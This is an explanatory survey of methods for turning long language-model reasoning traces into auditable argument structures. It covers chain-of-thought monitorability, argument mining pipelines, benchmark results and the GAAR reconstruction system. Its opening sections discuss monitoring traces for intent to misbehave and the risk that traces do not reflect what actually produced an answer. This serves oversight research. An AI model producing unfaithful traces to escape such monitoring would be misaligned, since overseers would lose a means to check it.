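# Reconstructing the argument in long chains of thought so that people can audit it

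## Long chains of thought and what it means to reconstruct an argument

A chain of thought, or trace, is the text that a language model writes while it works towards an answer. *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026) defines it as whatever the model produces before committing to a final answer. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long trace before answering.

Argument reconstruction is much older than chains of thought and is familiar from philosophy teaching. A reader restates a speech or essay as explicit premises, inferences and a conclusion, adding unstated premises and removing whatever has no bearing on the conclusion. If this works on a trace, it might reduce several pages of looping text to a dozen lines that a person can check one at a time. Those lines are useful only if they match the trace, and even if they match it perfectly, the trace may not show how the model got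 its answer.

### Why people want to read traces, and why they find it hard

A reasoning trace gives an overseer more information than the answer alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that when a system "thinks" in human language, people can monitor the text for an intent to misbehave. They also expected some misbehaviour to go undetected, and warned that the opportunity to monitor may be fragile.

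Developers already rely on chains of thought to monitor their models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well an observer can work out, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is behaving as its developers intended. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and acknowledges that the company has so far relied partly on chains of thought to achieve it. The same study concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they scale. At AISI, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that support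 monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

It is now common to have another language model read the chain of thought, but people still have reason to read it themselves. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and two versions of GPT-5.4, grade analyses of possible security holes in computer code. Even with the code, the trace, the answer and the reference answer, the jury marked only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. On one model's analyses, two human graders agreed with each other moderately (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either of them was about 0.15. Newer models may well do better, and this was a single kind of task. But if an overseer relies on a model's verdict,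 someone still has to be able to check that verdict.

People find traces hard to follow, though. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, gave nine experienced users of reasoning models a trace containing errors and asked them to follow it, find the faulty steps and explain the errors. Several complained that it was too long and had no summary. Four could not connect premises to conclusions once the text began to branch and correct itself. An online survey of nine people can show what readers struggle with but not how many errors they miss. Still, the complaints correspond to features of the text that researchers can measure. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) measures length, backtracking and redundancy (how closely each step resembles an earlier one).

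Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured redundancy differently, as the share of a correct trace that the model could do without. They cut traces from four models short at successive points, made the model answer at each cut, and looked for the earliest cut at which the answer was already right. On two sets of mathematics problems, between 61% and 93% of the steps, on average, came after that point. For two of the models, the first step alone was enough in more than half of the correct traces. These figures partly reflect how easy the problems were, since a model that could answer without any trace would also score as highly redundant. Readers also need steps that the model can do without, because a trace cut after its first step may still lead to the right answer but no longer contains the argument for it.

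False starts cause a different problem. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker grading each step may flag an error that the model later fixes. The flag is then correct, even though the trace as a whole is fine.

Providers of commercial products show many users a summary instead of the trace. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may remove the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor needs to judge confidence, and may make the original seem more coherent than it was. A reconstruction also shortens the trace, so it could have the same faults.

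### The parts of an argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. In "The lights are on, so somebody is home", the premise is that the lights are on and the conclusion is that somebody is home. An argument is deductively valid if its conclusion cannot be false when all its premises are true, and it is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument about the lights is not valid, because people sometimes go out and leave lights on, but its premise still makes the conclusion more likely.

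When several premises support one conclusion, it matters whether they are linked or convergent. Linked premises work together, and each gives little support alone. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (Hitchcock, 2014) gives an example: there is no life on Mars, because its atmosphere is in a stable equilibrium, and it would not be if there were life there. Convergent premises are separate reasons. *Introduction. Making Reasoning Visible* (Herman) gives two reasons to stay at a bar, its enticing cocktail menu and its exceptional ambience. If the first is removed, the second still supports staying. In an argument graph, a diagram with statements as nodes and arrows for the relations between them, linked premises share one arrow and convergent premises get an arrow each.

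The kind of support matters to an auditor because it affects how much damage one false premise does, but there is no mechanical test for it. Hitchcock adds the false premise "Mars is an asteroid" to the linked argument above, and the argument is no weaker. Hitchcock thinks that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter about which kind of support they have.

Arrows can stand for objections as well as support. "I have just watched the whole family drive away" attacks the conclusion that somebody is home. "That is only the sunset in the windows" attacks the premise that the lights are on. "The lights are on a timer" is an undercut, an objection to the step from premise to conclusion. It is consistent with the lights being on and with somebody being home. An audit that checks one statement at a time can easily miss an undercut, because every statement can pass.

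Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958) made that step a separate part of an argument. Toulmin was challenging the assumption, common among English-speaking philosophers of the time, that formal deductive logic could express any significant argument. In Toulmin's layout, the claim is that somebody is home and the grounds are that the lights are on. The warrant is the rule that connects the grounds to the claim, here that people in this house switch the lights off when they leave. The rebuttal is an exception that would cancel the rule, here the timer, and is closely related to the undercut. Researchers have since applied the layout to language models. *TRACE* (2026), a metric that scores chains of thought by their Toulmin structure, correlates with accuracy at 0.74 across 7 models and 39 benchmarks. Good structure and right answers therefore tend to go together, but a good score doesn't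 establish that a particular trace is right.

Arguments often leave their warrants, assumptions and rebuttals unstated. *GroundWork* (2026), which uses language models to help people build Toulmin-style arguments from documents, treats this as a central difficulty. An argument that lacks a premise it needs is an enthymeme, and the missing statement is an implicit premise. For example, "I think, therefore I am" needs the premise "if a person thinks, then they are". Herman observes that argument maps usually omit such premises to keep the main line of support visible. That is sensible in a classroom, but in an audit the omitted premise may be the one most worth checking.

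### From a text to a structure

Argument mining is the automatic extraction of claims, premises and the relations between them from text. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (Stab and Gurevych, 2016) divides the work into three stages. First, a program segments the text by separating argumentative passages from the rest and finding where each statement begins and ends. It then classifies each statement by type, such as claim or premise. Finally, it links the statements by relations such as support or attack. Mistakes carry forward, so a premise missed during segmentation will also be missing from the resulting graph of linked statements.

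Reconstruction changes the author's words, which mining of this kind mostly keeps. It uses four operations that Herman takes from the argumentation theorist Frans van Eemeren and colleagues: delete, add, substitute and reorder. Herman's example is Charles de Gaulle's radio appeal of 18 June 1940. De Gaulle asks whether the last word has been said, whether hope must disappear and whether the defeat is final, and he answers no. He claims to know the facts, assures his listeners that nothing is lost for France, promises that the means that brought defeat can one day bring victory, and exclaims three times that France is not alone.

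Substitution turns the rhetorical questions into assertions, and deletion removes the repetitions. Reordering moves "nothing is lost for France" up beside the questions it answers. Addition puts "French" before "defeat" so the line makes sense out of context. In other cases, addition supplies an implicit premise. Four propositions remain: the French defeat is not definitive, de Gaulle knows the facts, the means that defeated France can bring it victory, and France is not alone.

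Each of these edits is a judgement. Herman is unsure whether "the last word is not said" means the same as "hope must not disappear", but merges them anyway. The passage contains only one argumentative connective, "for", so the analyst has to supply the other links. The textbook remedy for such doubts is charity, which means choosing the reading that makes an unclear text more plausible. University of Idaho's *Argument Reconstruction By the Numbers* also recommends it. Charity suits a student reading de Gaulle, but an auditor who reads a trace charitably may repair the mistake that the audit was meant to find.

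The underlying choice is whether to restore the reasoning or describe the text, and Herman thinks philosophers and linguists will never entirely settle it. Philosophers rewrite the text because they want something they can evaluate, while linguists want to describe what is there, so they leave a rhetorical question as it is. An audit needs some rewriting and some description.

Traces are also unusual texts. Lee and colleagues note that schemes designed for essays and news have no category for a writer who stops to verify an earlier line. They add that each part of a trace depends only on what came before it, as in improvised speech, whereas an essay can open with a claim and justify it later.

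### A load on a beam

Suppose that someone asks a reasoning model whether a load of 1,200 kg is safe on a beam with a rating of 10 kN, that is, 10,000 newtons of force. An invented trace of ten steps might run:

1. I need to work out whether the beam can take this load.
2. The load is 120 kg.
3. 120 × 9.81 is about 1,177 N.
4. That is far below 10 kN, so it is safe.
5. Wait, let me look at the question again.
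6. The load is 1,200 kg, not 120 kg.
7. The beam's rating is 10 kN, which is 10,000 N.
8. 1,200 × 9.81 = 11,772 N.
9. That is over the limit.
10. So the answer is: unsafe.

Segmenting is easy here because each line contains one statement. Steps 1 and 5 are planning, steps 2, 6 and 7 are premises, steps 3, 4, 8 and 9 are inferences, and step 10 is the conclusion. Step 6 attacks step 2, and steps 3 and 4 are rejected along with it. Step 6 also supports step 8, steps 7 and 8 are linked support for step 9, and step 9 supports step 10.

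Deletion then removes steps 1 to 5 and the words "not 120 kg" in step 6. Substitution replaces "that is over the limit" with a sentence that names the force and the rating. Reordering moves the rating down to where it is used in the comparison. The result is a short argument: the load has a mass of 1,200 kg and each kilogram weighs 9.81 N, so the load weighs 11,772 N; the beam is rated at 10,000 N, so the load is unsafe.

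All the premises are true and the arithmetic is right, but the argument is not valid because no line connects the weight of the load to the safety of the beam. The reconstruction has to add a premise that does.

| Line | Statement | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The load has a mass of 1,200 kg. | Step 6 |
| P2 | Each kilogram weighs 9.81 N. | Step 8, as a factor in the sum |
| C1 | The load weighs 11,772 N. | Step 8; follows from P1 and P2 |
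| P3 | One beam carries the whole load. | Added |
| C2 | The force on the beam is 11,772 N. | Added; follows from C1 and P3 |
| P4 | The beam's rating is 10,000 N. | Step 7 |
| P5 | A load is unsafe if it puts more force on a beam than the beam's rating. | Added |
| C3 | The load is unsafe. | Steps 9 and 10; follows from C2, P4 and P5 |

P5 is close to being a definition of "rating". P3 is a claim about the site, and it could be false. With two beams sharing the load equally, each carries 5,886 N, comfortably under 10,000 N, and the answer reverses. (The word "equally" matters. If one beam took more than about 85% of the weight, it would still be over its rating.)

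Steps 6, 7 and 8 are equally true with one beam or two, so the objection "there are two beams" contradicts none of the premises in the short version. It is an undercut, which means it breaks the step from the premises to the conclusion. In the table, the same fact contradicts P3, which a person can check by looking at the beams. The main reason to write down implicit premises is that readers can then find the flaw by checking a stated line, instead of having to think of an objection that no line prompted.

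Ordinary measures of readability would not have detected the gap. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) grades traces on legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains all the steps a person needs to reach the same output). The beam trace would probably score well on both, because most readers would make the one-beam assumption themselves without noticing.

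There is no clear point at which to stop adding unstated assumptions. The argument also assumes that the load is static and that the beam is undamaged. An engineer would write down some of these assumptions, but listing them all could produce a forty-line table that is no easier to audit than the original trace. Deleting steps can also remove information that some readers need. Someone who only wants to check the answer can do without steps 2 to 5, but those steps show that the model first used 120 instead of 1,200 and concluded that the beam was safe, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust it with numbers.

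### Fidelity to the text and faithfulness to the computation

Fidelity to the text means that the reconstruction matches the trace. It distorts nothing, adds nothing without marking it, and omits nothing the conclusion depends on. Anyone can judge this by comparing the table with the ten steps. Faithfulness to the computation means that the trace matches whatever actually led the model to its answer, which that comparison can't determine.

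Suppose the model had settled on "unsafe" as soon as it processed the question, because questions of this type in its training data mostly had that answer. The ten steps could be word for word the same, and the table could reconstruct them just as accurately, even though they had no effect on the answer. Conversely, a careless reconstruction could keep step 2 and drop step 6 even if the steps did produce the answer.

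Li and colleagues count a step as faithful only if the model's internal activations encode its content and that encoding contributes causally to the output. Establishing this takes experiments on the model, and reading the steps seems to be a poor substitute. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each step mattered to the answer, then tried to infer this from the text alone. The inference worked reasonably well for incorrect responses but hardly at all for correct ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that correct answers often come with invalid traces, more often on harder problems, so a correct answer does not show that the argument before it is valid.

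Whether the argument is good is also a separate question, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the argument influenced the model. In one of the security analyses that Li and colleagues collected, a model claimed that null characters in a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury of models unanimously accepted this claim. Human reviewers rejected it because a null character marks the end of the text, and the function that measures the text stops at the same null character as the functions that copy it. A reconstruction that listed "the program copies more characters than it counts" as a numbered premise would have made the false statement visible to a reviewer.

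An auditor can learn something from a trace even if nobody has established that it is faithful. If the argument has a hole, the trace gives no adequate reason to accept the answer. But even when the argument has no holes, the model may still have had other grounds for its answer.

Any system that turns traces into arguments, and any experiment on one, therefore has four questions to face:

1. Is the structure true to the text? Comparing the reconstruction with the trace, line by line, can answer this.
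2. Are missing premises found and marked? P3 has to be in the table, and the table has to show that the trace never stated it.
3. Do people check better with it? They should find more of the real errors than readers of the plain trace do, without raising more false alarms, and only a test with readers can show that.
4. Does the text reflect what produced the answer? This takes evidence about the model itself, however good the reconstruction is.

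## Extracting an argument graph from ordinary prose

Whether an extracted structure is true to its text is easiest to test on short, finished prose. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns such prose into an argument graph with linked premises, implicit premises and undercuts. The system gives a language model (GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini) a series of narrow prompts, because models that attempt the whole graph in one pass often fail to maintain the overall structure.

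### From a paragraph to a graph

One of their examples comes from a textbook by Marcus Sacrini. In it, a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the college board does not want to lose their fees. The teacher might not have to do this if academic merit came first, but the director has told a meeting that financial balance is the priority.

The first prompt lists the components, meaning the statements that contribute to the argument, and permanently discards the rest. An optional second prompt merges components that paraphrase one another, elaborate the same point or form a single chain of reasoning. Merging keeps the graph small, but it can hide an inference inside a node. If "11,772 N" and "over the limit" became one node in the beam argument, a reader would no longer see the comparison with the rating as a separate step.

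Next, the model rewrites each component so that it makes sense alone, replacing pronouns and filling in omitted words. Rewriting can also correct the text. In the English version of the teacher argument, failure "would result in the students failing to drop out of the course", which literally means that they would stay, but in the rewritten component they drop out. That is obviously the intended meaning, but the graph doesn't show the change, and in a trace a slip like this could be the error an auditor is looking for.

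The model then picks the main conclusion and searches backwards from it for premises. For each conclusion, the model reads the full text and the list of components and identifies the components that support or attack it. Each of those then becomes a conclusion itself. On the beam trace, the search would go from "unsafe" to the comparison with the limit, then to the weight and the rating, and from the weight to the mass. Choosing the wrong main conclusion would misdirect the whole search. To prevent loops, the system doesn't let components it has already processed serve as premises again, so a figure that supports two separate steps may be linked to only one of them.

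The model then places each component that is still unattached. The graphs tend to be fragmented without this stage, but it may give a stray remark a link that the writer never intended. If components support each other in a circle, the system merges them into one. This hides the circular reasoning, which is a fault an auditor would want to see.

The next prompt separates linked from convergent premises. This distinction is easy to get wrong, and the paper's own figure captions reverse its definition by calling joint premises "convergent". The model then proposes implicit premises for each inference. For the teacher argument, it adds that the board will act to prevent failures and that the teacher has to obey the board, both of which are worth checking. For an argument about the causes of the universe, it adds the same premise twice, word for word, and such padding can make the premises that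 matter harder to find.

To find undercuts, the model classifies each attack as targeting a statement or an inference. This stage only sorts attacks already in the text, so it would not add the second beam.

Finally, the system deletes any direct link between two nodes that a longer path also connects, and draws the diagram. Most of these direct links are leftovers from the search. But sometimes a premise supports a conclusion both directly and through an intermediate step, and the conclusion then seems to depend only on the intermediate step.

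### Good scores on a textbook, poor ones on essays

The researchers first tested the system on 42 arguments from Sacrini's textbook, averaging 332 characters (roughly 55 words), and compared its output with Sacrini's own diagrams. It identified the right conclusion 92.5% of the time. For components, precision was 80.3%, recall 72.9% and F1 75.7. Accuracy for relations was 80.6%, but this covers only arguments in which at least two components matched the diagram.

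Two evaluators also rated the graphs from 1 to 3. The averages were 2.96 for completeness and 2.92 for fidelity to the text, which the paper calls faithfulness. Completeness was rated nearly perfect even though recall was 73%, which suggests that the system had merged many of the "missing" components instead of losing them. The researchers give the same explanation. Undercuts averaged 2.90, but only eight arguments had any, and the rating guide awarded a 3 where none was needed. If all the other arguments received a 3, the eight averaged about 2.5.

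To compare the pipeline with earlier work, Pirozelli and colleagues reduced it to four stages: finding components, choosing the conclusion, searching for premises and attaching leftovers. They ran it on the 402 student essays of *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* and on abstracts of clinical trials. The baseline was a system from *End-to-end Argument Mining with Cross-corpora Multi-task Learning* (Morio, Ozaki and colleagues, 2022), which was trained on annotated texts. In the table, span F1 measures how well a system found the components, and link F1 measures how well it connected the right pairs, regardless of whether the link is support or attack.

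| Texts | Measure | Pipeline | Pipeline, given the correct components | Trained 2022 system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays | Span F1 | 33.03 | – | 85.20 |
| Student essays | Link F1 | 0.41 | 22.88 | 55.72 |
| Biomedical abstracts | Span F1 | 59.65 | – | 70.93 |
| Biomedical abstracts | Link F1 | 20.82 | 51.51 | 39.74 |

Strict scoring explains much of the near-zero link F1 (0.41 out of 100). A component counts only if it starts and ends exactly where the annotators' version does. The essay guidelines exclude openers such as "On the other hand", so a model that includes one gets no credit for that component. When the researchers accepted a 60% overlap, F1 for the components rose to about 82 on the essays and 68 on the abstracts, so the system was mostly finding the right passages.

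A link is correct only if both ends match, so if a third of the components match, only about one link in nine will have both ends right. That would predict a link score of 2 or 3, which is still higher than the reported 0.41. The paper's appendix puts exact matches on the essays close to zero, which fits the link score better than the component score of 33.03 in the main results does.

Supplying the correct components removes the matching problem and raises the essay score to 22.88, still 33 points below a system that had to find its own components. Part of the gap may come from how the corpus relates each claim to the essay's main claim, which is with a "for" or "against" label instead of a link. The pipeline puts everything under one conclusion, so it draws those links, and the scoring may count them as errors. But the extra links can't explain much of the gap. The corpus has 6,089 components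 and 3,832 links, and a system that found all of those links, but also attached every remaining component except one per essay, would still score about 80. Most of the remaining shortfall must come from links that the pipeline missed or put in the wrong place.

On the abstracts, the pipeline with the correct components beat the trained system by almost 12 points, which Pirozelli and colleagues present as an improvement on the state of the art. The comparison is unfair because only the pipeline was given the correct components. When Morio and colleagues gave their own system the correct components, it scored 58.7 on support, 48.4 on partial attacks and 34.3 on attacks. Its average was 47.1, compared with 23.5 for the pipeline on the same three labels. These averages give rare attacks as much weight as common support links, so they may exaggerate the difference, but they are not evidence that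 the pipeline was ahead.

Trained systems have improved since then, but unevenly. *End-to-End Argument Mining through Autoregressive Argumentative Structure Prediction* (Das, Vaibhav and colleagues, 2025) reports a link F1 of 63.7 on the student essays, still with exact matching. On consumers' comments about debt collection, where one statement can support several others, their system scored only 35.8.

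### More than one acceptable graph

All these scores treat the annotators' graph as the only right one. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* includes a sample paragraph arguing that cloning will benefit people who need organ transplants. Two of its premises are that cloning shortens the healing process and that it shortens the wait for an organ. The reference graph treats the shorter wait as a reason for the faster healing. A reader could just as sensibly treat the wait as a direct reason for the benefit to patients, but would lose marks for both a missing link and a false one.

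Annotators disagree even about where one component ends and the next begins. In *Argumentation Mining in User-Generated Web Discourse* (2016), one annotator treated a passage about public schools as a single premise, while another divided it up. The essay annotators had 31 pages of guidelines, but their agreement on support links still reached a kappa of only 0.71. Review resolves some disagreements. When annotators for *A Corpus of Deep Argumentative Structures as an Explanation to Argumentative Relations* (2017) reviewed 145 cases in which they had differed, they found 78 of them acceptable after all, mostly because the relation had several readings or one annotator had made a small mistake. Other disagreements persist, and *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) separates inconsistencies caused by a hard task from genuine differences in how people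 read an argument. *Towards an Argument Mining Pipeline Transforming Texts to Argument Graphs* (2020) proposes one remedy, scoring a system against several reference graphs.

A single model also produces different graphs from the same text. Pirozelli and colleagues saw "considerable variability" between runs, although their scores come from one run per model. They suggest generating several graphs and keeping the most coherent. This seems like the wrong choice for an audit, because the most coherent graph may be the one that hides a gap in the argument. An auditor could more usefully compare the graphs and check the text wherever they differ.

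Some differences between graphs, such as drawing one node instead of two, may not change anyone's verdict. But if a graph of the beam argument showed the weight of the load and the rating of the beam as convergent premises, a reader who rejected the rating could wrongly believe that the weight alone was still enough to show the load was unsafe.

### How language models do on other argument benchmarks

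Prompted models are generally poor at finding exact boundaries. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 46 argument tasks. GPT-4.1 was the best at argument mining, with an average F1 of 0.597 when the prompt included a few examples. On one task, dividing web texts into argumentative and other spans, it scored 0.212 without examples. The best open model reached only 0.270 after training on that task.

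Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, avoided the boundary problem by giving Gemini 2.5 models pairs of correct components, each pair from a single paragraph of the student essays. The models labelled each pair as support, attack or no relation. Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone had an average F1 of 0.578 across the three labels. The average was 0.585 when two models debated the uncertain pairs before a judge, but 0.561 when they debated every pair. The best F1 for attacks was 0.427, on only 42 examples.

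They worried most that models would invent links and give plausible justifications that the text doesn't support, so they told the judge to reject any link without textual evidence. Even so, the debate system was worse than a small trained classifier at recognising unrelated pairs, with an F1 of 0.70 against 0.80, as one would expect from a model that finds too many links.

Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM-Based Argument Classification*, found a similar bias. Across models, the most common mistake was to label a neutral statement as an argument. GPT-5.2 correctly classified 78.0% of sentences as for a position, against it or no argument, and 91.9% in another collection that had only the first two labels. About 6,900 errors involved contrasts marked by words such as "but" or "however", where the model often gave too much weight to the clause before the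 contrast word. In about 430 cases a model reversed the position, often because it misidentified what "this" or "that" referred to. These are error counts, not rates, so they don't show how often models misclassify sentences that contain such contrasts.

In the same study, an annotator helped separate mistakes from alternative readings by re-examining 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 disagreed with the original labels. Nearly half of the sentences were borderline, but the annotator still judged the model wrong on 355 of the 442 (80%).

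Multi-step structures are harder. Gemechu, Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Reasoning in Large Language Models*, removed components from annotated arguments and asked models to pick the missing ones from a set of options. GPT-4o had an average F1 of 54 on chains of support and 27 where one premise supported several conclusions. When models had to fill in two consecutive steps of a chain, all except GPT-4o scored close to zero. When they had to find two independent premises for one conclusion, the early reasoning model o1-preview scored 42 and GPT-4o scored 32. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

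### What this means for traces

Reasoning traces are usually much longer than any of these texts. *Neural End-to-End Learning for Computational Argumentation Mining* (2017) found that the best system for linking components within a paragraph fell well behind a rival on whole essays. When given the correct components, the method of Pirozelli and colleagues had a link score of 51.5 on abstracts, which have about 7 components each, and 22.9 on essays, which have about 15. The two corpora differ in more than length, but the lower score on the longer texts is discouraging. Fifteen components make 210 ordered pairs, and a trace with 300 would make 89,700. The recursive search doesn't judge every pair separately, but it would still have to choose premises from a list of up to 300 components hundreds of times.

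Conclusions can also change within a trace. The pipeline looks for one main conclusion, but the beam trace has "safe" at step 4 and "unsafe" at step 10. Attaching leftovers could put the abandoned calculation in the final argument. Merging could combine "the load is 120 kg" with "the load is 1,200 kg" because the sentences are nearly identical, even though the difference between them is the mistake. If a model recalculates a figure to check it, merging the two calculations would hide the check. Traces are also full of "wait", "but" and "that", which are similar to the wording that caused errors for the models in the study by Pietroń and colleagues.

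A trace may be easier to analyze than an essay. It normally ends with a marked answer, so the conclusion should be easy to find. A program can also split the trace into numbered lines before any model reads it, which avoids most of the boundary problem and lets every rewritten node point back to its source. But this split only brings the pipeline close to having the correct components, and even with those it scored only 22.88 on the essays. The links in a trace therefore need more scrutiny than the boundaries. Annotation schemes made for traces, with labels for checking and backtracking, might help identify those links.

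Even if every link is correct, an argument graph records only which statements the writer offered in support of which others. To find out whether the conclusion follows, someone has to rewrite the argument as a list of premises and test whether they are enough to establish it.

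## Rewriting an argument as a valid list of premises

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAR (generalized automatic argument reconstruction), a system that attempts both to rewrite an argument and to test whether its conclusion follows. A language model does the rewriting, and a solver, a program that works out whether some logical formulas imply another, does the testing. Given a passage of prose, GAAR returns a numbered list of premises and a conclusion that follows from them deductively.

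One of its designers, the philosopher Gregor Betz, had worked on the problem for years. In *DeepA2* (2021), he and Kyle Richardson trained a language model to reconstruct mostly synthetic arguments. About 95% of its reconstructions were valid when the underlying inference was simple, but only 60% to 70% were when it was complex.

GAAR's immediate predecessor, AAR, needed no special training. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used it to break criticisms in peer reviews of AI papers into premises that someone could check. When a language model reconstructed the criticisms in one attempt, 89.5% of the results were valid, and people rated their fidelity 2.91 out of 5 on average. When AAR sent faulty reconstructions back to the model with an explanation, up to ten times, every result was valid and the average fidelity score rose to 4.47.

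### One argument through the loop

The GAAR paper shows how the engine processes a short argument about abortion. The argument is that we allow contraception, and abortion is in effect no different, because both prevent the development of a potential human being. The analogy is even closer with the morning-after pill. The conclusion is that if we allow these measures, we should allow abortion too.

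Before rewriting an argument, the language model checks it for fallacies. A formal fallacy is a mistake of logical form, such as "if it is snowing then it is cold, it is cold, so it is snowing." Informal fallacies are mistakes of other kinds, such as concluding from one bite that all dogs are vicious. GAAR leaves a formal fallacy unchanged and skips the validity check, because a valid version would no longer contain the mistake. It rewrites all other arguments in a valid form, including those with informal fallacies. Here it detects an informal fallacy, false equivalence. A wrong verdict could keep the loop running forever, so GAAR can revise the verdict after a set number of rounds.

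The model then writes a first reconstruction using templates for four types of argument: deduction, induction (generalizing from cases), analogy, and abduction (inferring the best explanation). It takes four premises from the text, including one about the morning-after pill, and adds two that link contraception to abortion.

Next, the model translates the list into first-order logic, a notation for objects, their properties and words such as "all". With *c* for contraception and *a* for abortion, the formulas that matter are:

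- L(c): we allow, or should allow, contraception.
- P(c) and P(a): each prevents the development of a potential human being.
- ∀x (P(x) → M(x)): anything that does so has the morally relevant property.
- ∀x∀y ((M(x) ∧ M(y) ∧ L(x)) → L(y)): if two things have that property and we allow one, we should allow the other.
- Conclusion, L(a): we allow, or should allow, abortion.

To test validity, the solver assumes that the conclusion is false and searches for a way to make all the premises true. It finds none here, so the argument is valid. P(c) and P(a) give M(c) and M(a), which together with L(c) give L(a). The solver then removes every premise that isn't necessary for any proof, which takes the morning-after pill out of the argument. The writer mentioned the pill to strengthen the analogy, but a deductive proof doesn't require premises that only make the conclusion more convincing.

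The model translates the surviving formulas back into English, and a judge (the same model with a different prompt) compares the result with the original. The judge checks that the premises and conclusion are the writer's own (accuracy), that nothing essential is missing (completeness), and that nothing is superfluous (parsimony). This version fails on accuracy. Its general rules are too broad, since they would also cover abstinence, and its conclusion now reads "we allow (or should allow) abortion", although the writer argued only that we should. The solver could not have caught the second mistake because the formula L covers both meanings.

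In the second round, the model gives "we allow" and "we should allow" separate formulas. It also replaces the general rules with two statements about contraception and abortion alone. The first is that if both prevent the development of a potential human being, they are relevantly similar in that respect. The second is that if they are relevantly similar in that respect and we allow contraception, we should allow abortion. This version passes every test, so the engine stops. The false equivalence remains, but it is now a numbered premise that a reader can dispute.

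### A catalogue of errors

Ryu and colleagues designed GAAR after running AAR on more varied arguments and recording what went wrong. The arguments came from the test portion of Arguinas, a collection of 3,175 arguments they assembled from debating handbooks, newspaper debates and language models.

| Error | Rate | Measured over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive argument recast as deductive | 80.6% | Inductive arguments | "The last five loads held, so this one will" gains the premise "this beam holds every load". |
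| Informal fallacy not reproduced | 81.6% | Arguments with an informal fallacy | "An official opposes vaccine mandates, so we should reject them" gains a better reason than the official's opinion. |
| Premise misstated | 44.2% | Reconstructions | "This medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "all medicines reduce cold symptoms". |
| Essential premise missing | 20.0% | Reconstructions | A reviewer makes two complaints and the list contains one. |
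| Unnecessary premise | 48.3% | Reconstructions | "If the paper fails to provide insights, it lacks insights." |
| Premise that the proof never uses | 32.2% | Reconstructions | The morning-after pill, before pruning. |

The two highest rates apply only to particular kinds of argument, so they don't mean that AAR got four in five of all arguments wrong. The paper gives no denominators, but the rates for misstated, missing and unnecessary premises match 53, 24 and 58 out of 120. They add up to more than 100% because one reconstruction can have several faults. These three rates may describe a partly upgraded version of AAR rather than the published one, since the paper gives them after describing how the engine was changed to handle fallacies and non-deductive arguments. GPT-5.2 made all the judgements behind the table, and the paper reports no human check of them. The catalogue is more useful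 as a list of faults to look for than as a measure of how common they are.

One of AAR's published reconstructions is missing a premise. A reviewer complained that a paper didn't show whether a model could break down unfamiliar questions, and didn't explain what made the model assemble the final answer correctly. The reconstruction includes only the first complaint as a premise. Either complaint is enough to prove that the paper "lacks insights on key questions", so the argument is valid without the second, and *ReviewScore* presents the reconstruction as faithful. But a reader who found the first complaint mistaken would wrongly conclude that the whole criticism had failed.

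Pruning an argument with convergent premises can remove independent reasons for the conclusion. AAR's code searched for the smallest set of premises that proves the conclusion. GAAR's code keeps any premise that belongs to at least one minimal proof, which protects independent reasons as long as each is sufficient alone. It doesn't protect a reason like the one about the morning-after pill, which supports the conclusion without proving it.

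### How valid and how faithful

To compare GAAR with plain prompting, Ryu and colleagues asked several language models to write a reconstruction in one attempt, using the same templates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then compared each result with GAAR's and chose the one more faithful to the text. In the table, a fidelity figure of 50% would mean that a method matched GAAR.

| Method | Valid | Fidelity wins against GAAR, ignoring ties |
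|---|---|---|
| GAAR | 100% | – |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning effort | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| Qwen3-235B, with thinking | 39.2% | 32.1% |

GAAR is far more faithful than AAR. It also leads the best plain prompting on fidelity, but the lead is too small to distinguish from a draw with only 241 test arguments. Its clear advantage is validity. When the researchers had invalid reconstructions automatically lose to valid ones, GPT-5.2's win rate fell to an average of 35.9% across three judges.

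A win rate also can't tell an auditor how faithful a reconstruction is. Two poor reconstructions could split the wins evenly, and so could two excellent ones. AAR shows how little the two kinds of score have to do with each other: people gave it 4.47 out of 5 on peer reviews, yet it won barely a fifth of its comparisons on debate arguments. (The texts and the underlying model were different as well.)

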